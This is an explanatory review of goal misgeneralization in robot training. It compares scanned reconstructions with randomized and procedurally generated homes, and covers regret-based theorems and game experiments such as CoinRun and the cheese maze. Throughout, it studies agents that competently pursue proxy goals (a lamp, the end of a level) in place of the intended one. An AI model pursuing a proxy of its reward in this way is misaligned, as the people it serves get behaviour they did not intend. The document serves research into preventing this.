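# Reconstructed versus Randomized Training Worlds: Effects on Goal Misgeneralization

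## Goal misgeneralization and the two ways of building a training world

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. A household robot gives a simple case. Suppose engineers train a robot to find televisions, and in every training home a lamp stands beside the television. The robot earns its reward by stopping next to the television, so driving to the lamp pays exactly as well. Then a family buys the robot, and their lamp is in the bedroom. The robot crosses the hall, steers round a chair, enters the bedroom and stops at the lamp. (The example is close to life: Deitke, Hendrix and colleagues (2022), in *Phone2Proc*, report a physical robot that ended its search for a television at a lamp.)

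The intended goal here is to find the television. Finding the lamp is a proxy goal, meaning a goal that earns nearly the same reward as the intended one in training but not in other settings. The robot's trip to the bedroom is goal misgeneralization because the robot navigates competently but to the wrong place. If it had spun in place in the hall or driven into a wall, that would have been a capability failure, in which an agent in a new setting loses the skill to act sensibly towards any goal.

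Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) introduced the distinction in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, including a game agent that ran past a coin to the end of the level, where coins had always been in training. They consider a wrong goal potentially more dangerous than lost skill, because a capable agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one mostly risks accidents. A single agent can show both failures. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a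 wrong order, the agent followed that partner skilfully and repeatedly incurred penalties.

"Goal" in this literature describes behaviour. Shah and colleagues say their definition requires no internal representation of a goal and no desire to pursue it. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, they also require that the agent still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that engineers could quickly tune it to do the task. If the robot in the lamp example never learned what a television looks like without a lamp next to it, it still misgeneralizes its goal under Langosco and colleagues' definition, because it acts purposefully and earns little reward. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it does so only if a little extra training would fix the problem, which someone watching the robot could not tell.

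### Policies, rewards and the move out of simulation

A policy is the rule that determines an agent's next action from what it observes. In most current robots, it is a neural network that takes camera images and outputs movements. A reward is a number that scores what happens at each step, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. The training distribution is the range of worlds used in training and how often each kind appears. The deployment distribution is the equivalent for the worlds the agent encounters in use. In the example, the deployment distribution includes many homes where the lamp and television stand apart, but the training distribution includes none.

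Langosco and colleagues list two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must coincide with the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. Both are easy to meet, because almost any real task needs varied training and complicated environments contain many proxies. Meeting both doesn't guarantee the failure, because the goal the agent learns depends on what is easy to learn with the given network and training method. For example, a bright lamp may well be easier to pick out across a room than a dark screen.

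Robot engineers do much of their training in simulation, where thousands of robots can practise in parallel without injuring anyone. Sim-to-real transfer is how well behaviour learned in simulation works on a physical robot. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, distinguishes two quantities that people often confuse. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and real worlds, in both physics and sensor data. The performance gap is the difference in expected total reward, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, when the same policy π runs in both. A policy trained in a quite inaccurate simulator can still have a small performance gap.

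The performance gap is an unreliable measure of goal misgeneralization. A robot that crashes and a robot that drives to the lamp instead of the television both lose reward in the real home, so both widen the gap. If the real home happens to have its lamp beside the television, a lamp-seeking robot shows no gap.

### Randomized and generated worlds

Domain randomization means training on worlds in which engineers randomize chosen properties. Early users of the method trained a drone on varied simulated scenes and then flew it through real hallways. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to a task that needs more precision, training a network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. For every training image, their software randomized the positions and textures of all the objects, the set of distractor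 objects, the textures of the table, floor and robot, the lights, and the camera position within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 centimetres. The textures were checkers, gradients and flat colours, and were not meant to be realistic. The researchers hoped that, with enough variation in simulation, the network would process a real photograph as one more variation. The method worked, and the network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres on average. This result concerns perceptual skill, since the task did not involve choosing between goals.

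The properties engineers leave fixed matter as much as the ones they vary. Tobin's team fixed the height of the table because they were estimating positions from a single uncalibrated camera. They randomized the colours of the target objects, so the network could rely only on size and shape. *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) instead randomized the textures of the robot, table, wall and floor but not those of the objects, because the robot arm had to tell objects apart by colour. Randomizing a property trains a policy to ignore it, so engineers have to know beforehand which properties the task doesn't depend on.

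Engineers can randomize physics in the same way, with similar limits, by drawing random values for mass, friction or motor delay. The survey *World Models* (2026) points out that these values go into a physics engine whose assumptions, such as perfectly rigid contact, stay fixed. Automated versions of the method widen the ranges as training proceeds, but the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that they still adapt only the parameters that someone selected. Randomizing wallpaper and friction across a million training images would still leave the lamp beside the television in every one. To break that link, the software has to randomize the lamp's position independently of the television's.

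Procedural generation builds many worlds automatically from rules and random draws. It varies the rooms and their contents, whereas texture or physics randomization changes only how a fixed scene looks or behaves. The best-known generator for household robots is *ProcTHOR* (Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues, 2022). It starts from one of 16 room specifications (for example, one bedroom, one bathroom, a kitchen and a living room), creates a floor plan, connects the rooms with doors, sets the lighting, and furnishes the house from a library of 1,633 objects in 108 categories. Finally, it checks that a robot can reach every room. Generating 10,000 houses took an hour on one workstation.

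The generator draws at random only within rules, many of which govern which things go together. A television always sits on a stand or hangs on a wall, and one of the generator's 18 furniture groups has sofas and armchairs facing a television on its stand. Each object category has a weight for each room type, from 0 (a fridge in a bathroom) to 3 (a bed in a bedroom). Materials vary only within a category, so an apple never gets the skin of an orange.

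Deitke and colleagues have a good reason for this. If a toilet could turn up anywhere, a robot would face a much harder search and could not learn to look in the bathroom first. But a regularity that helps the search can also serve as a proxy for the goal. A robot looking for a television could drive to whatever the sofas face and do fairly well in such houses. It would sometimes fail, because the generator also hangs televisions on walls without arranging seating around them. So procedural generation replaces the accidental correlations of any one home with those its designers wrote down.

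The meaning of "domain randomization" varies between fields. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses the term for any training on situations drawn from a fixed distribution, including procedurally generated mazes. Roboticists more often use it to mean randomizing textures, lighting and physics.

### Reconstructed worlds

Reconstruction means building a simulated world from scans, photographs or measurements of a real place. *3D Scene Generation* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from generative methods, which model a distribution of scenes and sample new ones from it, whereas reconstruction recovers a particular observed scene. A correlation in a reconstructed home therefore comes from the real home. It may help an agent if real homes generally share it, or mislead the agent if it was peculiar to that home.

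Reconstructions differ a good deal in how much of the place they preserve and in whether anyone can rearrange it afterwards.

| Training world | Can objects move? | A lamp that stood beside the television |
|---|---|---|
| Raw 3D scan | No | Stays there |
| Gaussian splat | Only after extra work to separate and label objects | Stays there unless someone edits the scene |
| Scan with objects replaced by 3D models | Yes | Stays there until someone moves it |
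| Hand-built replica | Yes, if built from separate models | Stays there for as long as the replica is exact |
| Varied copies generated from a scan | Yes | Depends on what the scan records |

A raw 3D scan is made by carrying special cameras through a building and stitching the images into a mesh, a surface of many small polygons. *Towards Physically Executable 3D Gaussian for Embodied Navigation* (Miao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains that this mesh is one continuous surface in which furniture merges with the floor and walls, so a chair is not a separate object. Separating it later takes a lot of work, which is why large scan collections such as Habitat-Matterport 3D, with its 1,000 buildings, are used for navigation and not for handling objects.

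A Gaussian splat stores a scene as many small coloured blobs. Each has a position, a stretched shape, a colour and an opacity, which software fits to photographs until the rendered views match. The results look far more like photographs than most meshes do. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Habitat-GS*, note that the blobs are easy to edit but have no well-defined surface, so a simulator cannot use them to detect collisions. Their simulator uses the splat only to render camera images and keeps a separate map for movement. A plain splat also lacks object labels. Miao and colleagues add labels, and they add physics by placing invisible solid shapes behind the visible blobs, keeping most of the shapes fixed and making a chosen subset movable.

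A splat scene can come from a real place or a virtual one, and the file format does not show which. Miao's team made their 1,000 splat scenes from homes that artists had designed on a computer, using about 3,000 virtual views per scene. Xia's team then mixed those scenes with splats of real places at a ratio of four to one. A robot trained on this mix learned mostly in photorealistic homes that never existed, so its results are weaker evidence about reconstruction than readers might assume from the word "splat".

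Replacing scanned objects with 3D models makes furniture movable but loses some fidelity. The most faithful version is a replica that an artist builds by hand from separate models. Deitke and colleagues trained one robot on a replica of a small real apartment. The replica took five days to build, and they consider this impractical to do routinely. From here on, an "exact replica" is one that keeps objects in their original positions, whether or not the software allows them to be moved.

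Their own method produces varied copies, which keep the structure of a reconstructed place but change objects, positions or appearance. A person walks through the building with an iPhone for a few minutes. The phone records walls, doors, windows and a box for each large object of 16 types, including sofas, tables, beds and televisions. For each box, software picks a library object of the same kind with an overlap of at least 75 percent. It then adds small objects, floor clutter, materials and lighting at random, and can produce a thousand versions of the building in about an hour.

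The scan drops the lamp beside the television because lamps are not among the 16 types, and any lamp in the copies is placed at random. The television stays opposite the sofa in every copy. Varied copies therefore break correlations that involve small objects and preserve those among large ones, which may not be the division an engineer would choose.

Reconstruction has become practical for a single customer's home. *One Scan is Enough* (2026) describes a system that adapts a navigation policy to a building using one Gaussian-splat scan of it. The system automatically produces practice instructions, reference paths and training signals from the scan.

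### What a success rate leaves out

Most studies that compare training worlds report a success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completed the task. In object-goal navigation, where the robot must find an object of a named category in a building and stop beside it, researchers usually also report success weighted by path length (SPL), which gives less credit for successes that involved detours. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that researchers cannot tell from such averages where or why a transfer failed, and that two policies with the same success rate can differ a lot in robustness.

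A robot that has learned a proxy goal can have a higher success rate than one that has learned the intended goal. In a hypothetical but plausible test, two robots must find the television in each of a hundred homes, ninety of which have a lamp beside it. One robot heads for lamps and never gets lost, so it succeeds ninety times. The other heads for televisions but gets lost in fifteen homes, so it succeeds eighty-five times. Someone choosing by success rate would therefore pick the lamp robot. Likewise, a new training world may raise the success rate by improving obstacle avoidance or making the test homes' walls look more familiar, without correcting the robot's goal.

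Finer measures of movement don't help much in detecting goal misgeneralization. Miao and colleagues score how long a robot scrapes along furniture and how smoothly it turns, but a robot could do well on both and still go to the wrong room.

Evidence about the goal has to come from a distinguishing situation, one in which pursuing the proxy costs reward under the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this exact. Write V(π, w) for the total reward that policy π can expect in world w under the intended goal. World w distinguishes the goals by a margin C if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best achievable value by more than C:

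max V(π′, w) − V(π, w) > C, with the maximum over all policies π′.

When the lamp is beside the television, the shortfall is about zero, so even repeated trials in that home can't show which goal the robot learned. When the lamp is in the bedroom, the shortfall is most of the reward.

The test is then to put the two objects in different places and record whether the robot stops at one, the other, or neither. Neither counts as a separate outcome because it probably reflects a capability failure. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran this test on a large scale with agents in small mazes. They offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects, ran 100 trials per pair, and counted how often it reached each object first and how often it ran out of time. A single score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the more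 frequent choice in about 90 percent of the others. Nothing in the agents' training had required their choices to be this orderly, and the result is some reason to think that "the goal an agent pursues" is something one can measure, at least in a maze.

One stop at the lamp would still be weak evidence of goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues diagnose it only if the agent behaves well in training but badly in the new setting, visibly keeps its skills there, and is now close to optimal at some other task. Langosco and colleagues express a similar idea by comparing two explanations of the agent's path. They count it as goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little reward and its path is more probable for an agent that optimizes some reward than for an arbitrary policy with no goal. They also acknowledge that several proxies can fit the same path. A robot that stops at the lamp may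 be after lamps, bright spots, or the corner of the room, and telling these apart takes further trials that put them in different places.

All of this depends on being able to rearrange the world. *NavArena* (2026), which builds navigation tests automatically from Gaussian splats, still works mostly with static scenes. An experimenter who suspects that an agent relies on the lamp rather than the television would have to find static scans of homes where the two are already apart, and those homes will differ in many other ways. If the objects can be moved, the experimenter can put the lamp in the bedroom and change nothing else.

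## Theory: when training separates the goal from its proxies

An engineer who can move the lamp away from the television in testing can also do so in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues partly answered how often the two must be separated before training corrects a robot that seeks the lamp. Their theorems directly concern the goal an agent pursues, because they compare policies that are optimal for the proxy with the best policies for the intended goal.

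### The share of worlds that distinguish the goals

In their model, a level is one fully specified world, such as a home with a particular layout, furniture and starting point. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, so training there never penalizes pursuit of the proxy. In a distinguishing level, a policy that pursues the proxy can fall short of the best possible performance on the intended goal by more than the margin C. The share of training levels that distinguish the goals is α, and the share of deployment levels that do is β. The worrying case is when α is close to zero and β is close to one.

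Training rarely finds the best possible policy, so in the model it can return any policy whose average reward is within a tolerance ε of the best. Rewards are scaled so that the total in any level lies between 0 and 1. By Theorem 1, if α is at most ε, at least one policy within the tolerance is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best achievable reward there.

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses no reward in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1, the maximum available, in distinguishing levels. Distinguishing levels make up only a share α of training, so the average training loss is at most α, which is within ε. In deployment, the policy loses more than C in each of a share β of the levels.

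Suppose engineers generate 10,000 homes and the lamp stands apart from the television in 100 of them, so α = 0.01. Their training method has a tolerance of ε = 0.02. Every customer keeps the lamp in another room, so β = 1, and a robot that goes to the lamp in such a home loses more than 0.9 of the reward, so C = 0.9. In training, the lamp-seeking robot loses nothing in 9,900 homes and at most 1 in each of the other 100, so its average loss is at most 0.01, which is within the tolerance. In customers' homes, its average loss is more than 0.9. A robot that heads for televisions but wastes 0.015 of the reward in every home by turning clumsily would lose more than the lamp-seeking robot in training but far less in customers' homes.

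It doesn't follow that any α above ε is safe. The lamp robot loses more than αC in training, so training is sure to reject it once αC reaches ε, which here takes about 222 homes out of 10,000. A robot that goes to the lamp in only half of the distinguishing homes would survive until there were roughly twice as many. (In the gridworld experiments that accompany the theorems, agents needed between 1 and 10 percent.)

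The theorem also shows only that the acceptable policies include a bad one. Whether training finds it depends on the network and its history, and Brown and Young provide some evidence on this from their maze agents. The agents tended to generalize by an object's shape more than its colour. When they trained on one goal and then another, they still valued features of the first goal somewhat, even if the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned much less about the new feature. These were small networks in small mazes, but the results give reason to doubt that a short final stage of training in a reconstructed home would undo a goal learned in thousands of generated homes.

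With α at zero, better optimization doesn't help. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, as a step in a paper about getting AI systems to report their beliefs honestly. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. Consider a training method that may return any agent that is perfectly capable in training. When the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that diverges badly from it elsewhere, this method may return an agent that pursues the other goal elsewhere. Watching the robot longer in the training homes also has limits. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on what anyone can predict about an agent in new environments from its past behaviour, even assuming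 that a model of the world guides it.

### Minimizing worst-case regret

The shortfall that defines a distinguishing level is called regret. It is the best achievable reward in a level minus the reward the policy gets. Standard training minimizes average regret over a fixed distribution of levels. Minimax expected regret, the alternative that Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse, minimizes regret under whichever distribution is worst for the policy.

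This is like a game against an adversary that chooses the homes. If the robot heads for lamps, the adversary chooses only homes where the lamp and television are apart, even if such homes were originally rare. The robot's average loss in training rises from 0.01 to more than 0.9, so training removes this behavior. The designers don't have to know that the lamp is the proxy, because the adversary selects homes only for high regret.

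By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best achievable reward in deployment, for every deployment distribution over the same levels. The smallest possible worst-case regret is zero, because the basic model assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in and can therefore act optimally in each one. The policy's worst-case regret is thus at most ε, and its regret in deployment cannot be higher, because the adversary could have chosen the deployment distribution. In the example, the loss in customers' homes is at most 0.02. Conversely, any policy within ε of optimal under every such distribution is also within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret.

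Maximizing the worst-case reward gives no such protection. If one home has its television behind a locked door, every robot earns zero there, so the lamp robot and the television robot have the same worst case. Regret is the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward earned. In the locked home that gap is zero for every robot, so the home doesn't affect the comparison.

The second step of the proof fails for a real robot, which sees a home through a camera. Two homes may look identical from the front door and have their televisions at opposite ends, so no single policy can be optimal in both. Some regret is then unavoidable, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term to the guarantee equal to the unavoidable regret in the worst case minus the unavoidable regret in deployment. If any robot must incur a regret of 0.30 in the hardest homes but only 0.05 in customers' homes, the guarantee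 weakens from 0.02 to 0.27. A robot that goes after lamps in a quarter of customers' homes could still satisfy it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest refining the rule by applying further criteria once the worst case cannot improve.

### Generated and scanned homes in the same model

Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not consider reconstruction, so applying their model to it is an inference. If the model does apply, randomization and reconstruction affect different quantities. Randomization can raise α. If software places the lamp in one of five rooms, independently of the television, the two end up in different rooms in 80 percent of homes. The lamp robot then loses more than 0.72 on average in training. Randomizing the wallpaper does not change α.

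Reconstruction can shrink the difference between α and β. If engineers scan a fair sample of the homes where the robot will work, the training and deployment distributions are nearly the same. A policy within ε of the best in one is therefore within about ε of the best in the other. This holds for any policy, including one that pursues lamps. The table continues the example, with C = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.02.

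| Training homes | Customers' homes | Lamp robot's average loss in training | Its average loss in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, lamp apart in 1% | Lamp apart in all | At most 0.01: accepted | More than 0.9 |
| Scanned, lamp apart in 1% | Same as the scanned homes | At most 0.01: accepted | At most 0.01 |
| Scanned, lamp apart in 1% | Rearranged, lamp apart in half | At most 0.01: accepted | More than 0.45 |
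| Generated, lamp in one of five rooms at random | Any | More than 0.72: rejected | Does not arise |

The second and third rows describe the same robot. While customers' homes resemble the scans, its wrong goal causes almost no loss, and a success rate would not reveal it. When people buy new furniture, move house or put the lamp in the bedroom, the loss rises to more than 0.45. Close resemblance between training and deployment keeps the loss from goal misgeneralization low only while the resemblance lasts.

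Reconstruction can also raise α, if real homes vary enough and engineers scan enough of them. Suppose the lamp and television are apart in one real home in ten. With five randomly chosen scans, the chance that none shows this is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. With fifty scans, it is about half a percent. A large collection of scans may well separate an everyday proxy from the goal without anyone planning it, but a replica of one apartment does so only if the owner happened to keep the two apart.

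The last row of the table depends on an assumption about how networks generalize. Training rules out a policy that pursues lamps everywhere, but the model allows a policy to depend on the level. A policy that finds televisions in all the training homes and lamps in all others would get a perfect training score at any α. A network seems unlikely to learn this policy from a million varied homes, since it would have to store what distinguishes them from other homes. With five scanned homes, one of which has the lamp away from the television, a network could more easily learn that home as an exception.

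Roboticists usually justify domain randomization by a weaker condition. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) gives it as the hypothesis that the real world's parameters have a probability above zero under the randomized distribution, so training could produce the real world. The worked example meets that condition, since homes like the customers' make up 1 percent of training, but the lamp robot still passes. Worlds like the real one therefore have to appear often in training, not merely be possible.

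*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves bounds on regret in the real world, which is closer to what matters here. This regret is the difference in value between the best policy for the real world and the policy that domain randomization returns. The paper shows that it can be small under mild conditions, without any real-world training data. A small enough regret would rule out pursuit of the lamp, but only in homes where the lamp and television are apart.

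### How much one cue reveals about another

The share α measures how often the proxy and the goal diverge. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a proxy predicts the right action across a whole training set, to explain why robot arms trained on merged datasets sometimes follow the camera angle and ignore the instruction. The paper studies shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right action without being what makes it right. Its formula measures the opportunity for a shortcut in the training data, not the policy's success or the goal it ends up with.

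They model a training set as an equal mixture of two sources, which could be two laboratories or two homes. Let u be the factor that should determine the action and v one that should not. In the running example, u is the television's position and v is the lamp's. The entropy H(u) is the uncertainty about u in bits, so eight equally likely positions have an entropy of 3. The mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits by which knowing one factor reduces uncertainty about the other. Xing and colleagues normalize it:

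2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)).

The result is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Now assume that u and v vary independently within each source, and that no value of either factor occurs in both sources. The normalized mutual information is then

4 / (C_div + 4),

where C_div is the diversity within the sources, the sum of the four entropies of u and v in source one and source two. (It has nothing to do with the margin C.)

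The robot can tell from the lamp's position which home it is in, but learns nothing more about the television. Identifying one of two equally likely homes provides one bit of information, so I(u, v) = 1. The total uncertainty about each object is its average uncertainty within a home plus that one bit, so H(u) + H(v) = C_div/2 + 2. Dividing 2 by this sum gives the formula.

Two unchanging scans have no diversity within either home, so C_div is 0 and the formula gives 1, meaning that a robot that saw only the lamp could work out the television's position every time. Now suppose that software draws each object's position independently from eight equally likely spots in each home. The four entropies are 3 bits each, C_div is 12, and the formula gives 4/16 = 0.25. The robot could then guess the television's position correctly one time in eight.

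Adding a few more unchanging scans does not lower the normalized mutual information. With m scans that have no positions in common, the mutual information and both entropies all equal log₂ m, so the normalized value stays at 1. It also stays at 1 if v is the wallpaper, the front door or anything else unique to one scan, since each identifies the home and therefore the television's place in it. A network might solve every training home by recognizing it. It might not do so with a thousand scans, because memorizing a thousand homes may be harder than learning to recognize televisions. The formula does not account for this difference in difficulty.

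Xing and colleagues argue that in a linear model that starts from zero, the first training step changes each factor's weight in proportion to the factor's covariance with the correct action. If the values of an irrelevant factor are ten times as far apart, its weight changes about ten times as much in that step. This favours conspicuous proxies, which is consistent with the maze results, though a deep network that processes camera images is very different from a linear model.

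They also claim an upper bound of 1 − C_div/(C_div + 4 − C_int) for overlapping sources, where C_int adds up the probability that each source gives to values found in both. As stated, this bound is wrong. A counterexample has two homes in which the television and the lamp can each be in the living room or the bedroom. Software places each object independently, choosing the living room 90 percent of the time in the first home and the bedroom 90 percent of the time in the second. Every value occurs in both homes, so C_int is 4 and the bound is zero. But the lamp and the television share a room in 82 percent of the training set, and the normalized mutual information is 0.32, above the bound. Overlap removes the correlation completely only if at least one of the two objects also has the same room frequencies in both homes. Varied copies that move the lamp occasionally would therefore leave much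 of the correlation, which fits Theorem 1.

The assumption that factors vary independently within each source matters just as much. If a generator always moves the sofa and the television together, their positions become more varied but stay correlated. Xing and colleagues saw this in simulation, where giving each task its own camera angle increased diversity but made shortcut learning worse.

### Randomization as a causal intervention

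Scanning more homes and drawing positions at random can both separate two objects, but in different ways. In real homes, the lamp and the television share a cause, because people put both near where they sit in the evening. Scanning more homes samples more of that same arrangement, including the exceptions where the two are apart. Drawing positions at random removes the influence of the shared cause. In causal inference, setting a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes, is called an intervention.

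*Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (Mozifian, Zhang et al., 2020) interprets domain randomization as a set of interventions on the environment's variables. It assumes that the state variables X₁ to Xₙ are linearly related to the reward, with Gaussian noise. If the training data include an intervention on every variable, the direct causes of the reward are identifiable, meaning that enough data would single them out. The interventions can be unrealistic, such as a texture that exists nowhere or an absurd coefficient of friction, as long as they vary something that also varies in reality. On this account, an agent could learn more about the goal from a crude generated home where the lamp moves freely than from a photorealistic scan where it is fixed.

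The condition that every variable must vary is demanding, because randomization breaks only the correlations whose factors it varies. If the software randomizes the lamp but leaves the sofa facing the television, the sofa remains as good a predictor as before. The theorem also concerns what an ideal statistician could learn from the data, and a trained network may learn less. In experiments with simulated arms, policies overfitted to the randomized training scenes unless Mozifian and colleagues added an objective that rewarded the network for treating equivalent scenes alike. On a physical arm, a policy trained with that objective touched its target in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 5 of 10 without it. Ten trials are too few to establish a difference with any confidence, and success rates don't show what the arm was reaching for when it failed.

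A second theorem in the same paper shows that an intervention is harmless if the altered world has the same rewards and responds to actions in the same way. Recolouring the background meets this condition, but recolouring the target doesn't if the task is to reach the red object. Moving a solid lamp doesn't meet it either, because the robot can bump into the lamp in its new place. The move may still be harmless, but the theorem guarantees this only for changes of appearance, not for the rearrangements that would separate a lamp from a television.

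Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that in almost all decision problems of the type they study, an agent with low regret under a large set of interventions must have learned an approximately correct causal model of its environment. When the regret is small, the errors in the model shrink in proportion to it. For the proof, they imagine blending interventions gradually and noting the mixture at which the agent's best decision changes. Enough of these mixtures reveal the probabilities and causal links of the environment. The proof covers only decisions that do not alter the environment, which excludes a robot that walks around in it. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions do alter their environment, and apply it to partially observed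 tasks.

Extensive randomization does not guarantee that a robot learns the intended goal. The theorem implies that a robust agent has learned a causal model, but not that randomization makes an agent robust. Richens and Everitt say that rewarding an agent across many environments may not be enough to produce a causal model. It cannot produce one if the training data leave the causal structure undetermined, as a set of fixed scans may.

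The other missing step concerns the agent's goal, because Richens and Everitt take the reward function as given. Friedl and colleagues point out that an agent could therefore learn the true causal structure of its environment and still adopt a goal that differs from the training objective in other environments. Richens and Everitt prove that a correct causal model is enough to find good policies for any reward that depends on the modelled variables. A robot that understands that lamps and televisions are separate objects is better equipped to find either one, but it learns to prefer televisions only through reward in homes where the two are apart.

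### Whether training can reach and reward the right cases

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that engineers can train in distinguishing levels once they have identified them. This is true of a simulator with movable objects but not of a raw scan, where the guarantee of Theorem 2 becomes empty. If no level in the simulator has the lamp away from the television, the lamp robot's worst-case regret is zero, and minimax training does no more than standard training to rule it out. In practice, training is also limited to the levels that the search method can reach. An adversary that replays levels drawn from the training distribution has no distinguishing levels to replay when α is zero. An adversary that edits levels can create them, but only if its edits can separate the lamp from the television.

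The separation also has to be large enough to affect the reward. Suppose the simulator rewards the robot for stopping within a metre of the television. If the lamp moves from 50 to 80 centimetres from the television, the robot's view changes, but a robot that goes to the lamp still gets the reward. A set of varied copies that shifts every object slightly could therefore look diverse but contain no levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy.

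The other assumption is that the reward is correct in the levels that distinguish the goals. This is fairly safe for generated homes, because the software itself placed the television. A reconstruction's labels come from a scan, which can be wrong. If the scan labels a large mirror as a television, the robot earns reward for stopping at the mirror, and better optimization makes it do so more reliably. Friedl and colleagues prove a version of this for question-answering systems. They show that if the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent reproduces the evaluator's answers, including the mistakes. An agent may still do this if the evaluator is right throughout training and errs only elsewhere. The parallel with navigation is loose, but it suggests checking labels first in the unusual homes, because they are the most likely to be mislabeled and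 they provide the information about the goal.

However many levels the engineers build, none will exactly match a physical home, because real light, carpet and camera noise differ from their simulated versions. Theorem 2 gives no guarantee outside the levels it covers. The best theoretical argument for reconstruction is therefore that a good scan, specifically one whose objects can move, brings the levels closer to the place where the robot will work.

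## Game experiments that plant a known proxy

Theorem 1 shows that a policy pursuing the proxy can pass training, but a network might still never learn such a policy. Researchers have tested whether networks do learn one in games where they planted the proxy themselves. They tie a feature to the reward in training, separate the two in testing, and count how often the agent pursues each. The earliest evidence comes from two 2022 papers, one by Langosco and colleagues and one by Shah and colleagues, and from a 2023 study of colour and shape. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the most systematic measurements in 2025, and Brown and Young added the newest in 2026.

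These experiments measure the goal an agent pursues, which most robot studies don't. They also isolate causes well, because researchers can change how often the proxy and the intended goal diverge without changing the rest of the game. But they are a poor guide to how often goal misgeneralization happens by accident because, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, researchers designed many of the examples to produce it. None of the studies trained an agent in a reconstructed place, so they can show what kind of variation a training world needs but not whether scans of real places contain it.

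### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In these levels, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it at random, the agents still got through the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

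Software had generated every one of those levels at random. The game comes from Procgen, a collection built to make agents learn general skills instead of memorizing levels. The agents did learn general skills. But while the layouts and enemies varied, the coin was always at the end of the level, so reaching one meant reaching the other.

When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, agents missed it far less often in testing, and higher percentages helped more. Shah and colleagues replicated both the failure and the fix using a different training algorithm and a network with memory.

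An agent running to the end of a level sometimes hits the coin by accident, so both teams checked what would happen if the coin were invisible. Shah and colleagues found that their agent earned nearly the same reward either way, which suggests that it ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents hit visible coins more often than an agent that couldn't see them would, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level during training. Their agents may have been slightly attracted to the coin, though much less than to the end of the level.

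"The end of the level" could mean several things, such as the far right or the wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to distinguish them. In all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it continued through it, so its proxy was moving right. The training method also produces a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's learning. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. The policy and its critic had learned different proxies, so engineers can't reliably infer a policy's goal from its critic.

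The researchers judged these agents by watching where they went. They also tested their formal definition on scripted paths in a small grid, calculating the probability that each path came from a goal-seeker rather than an arbitrary policy. The probability was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's old location and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered. The method correctly separated goal misgeneralization from capability failure, but the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds, so it is not yet a practical test for robots.

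### How far the reward has to move

In another of the 2022 games, based on an idea Evan Hubinger proposed in 2019, a mouse searches generated mazes for cheese. If the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, widening the region from one run to the next. Agents trained with wider regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but to the researchers' surprise, agents still used the location as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

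A likely explanation is that an agent can head for the corner first and look for cheese only once it gets close. That strategy earns nearly full reward as long as the cheese stays near the corner. Similarly, a robot might train in copies of a home where the television's position varies only along one wall, and learn to drive to that wall and look around. It would have no reason to search another room, even though the television moved in every copy.

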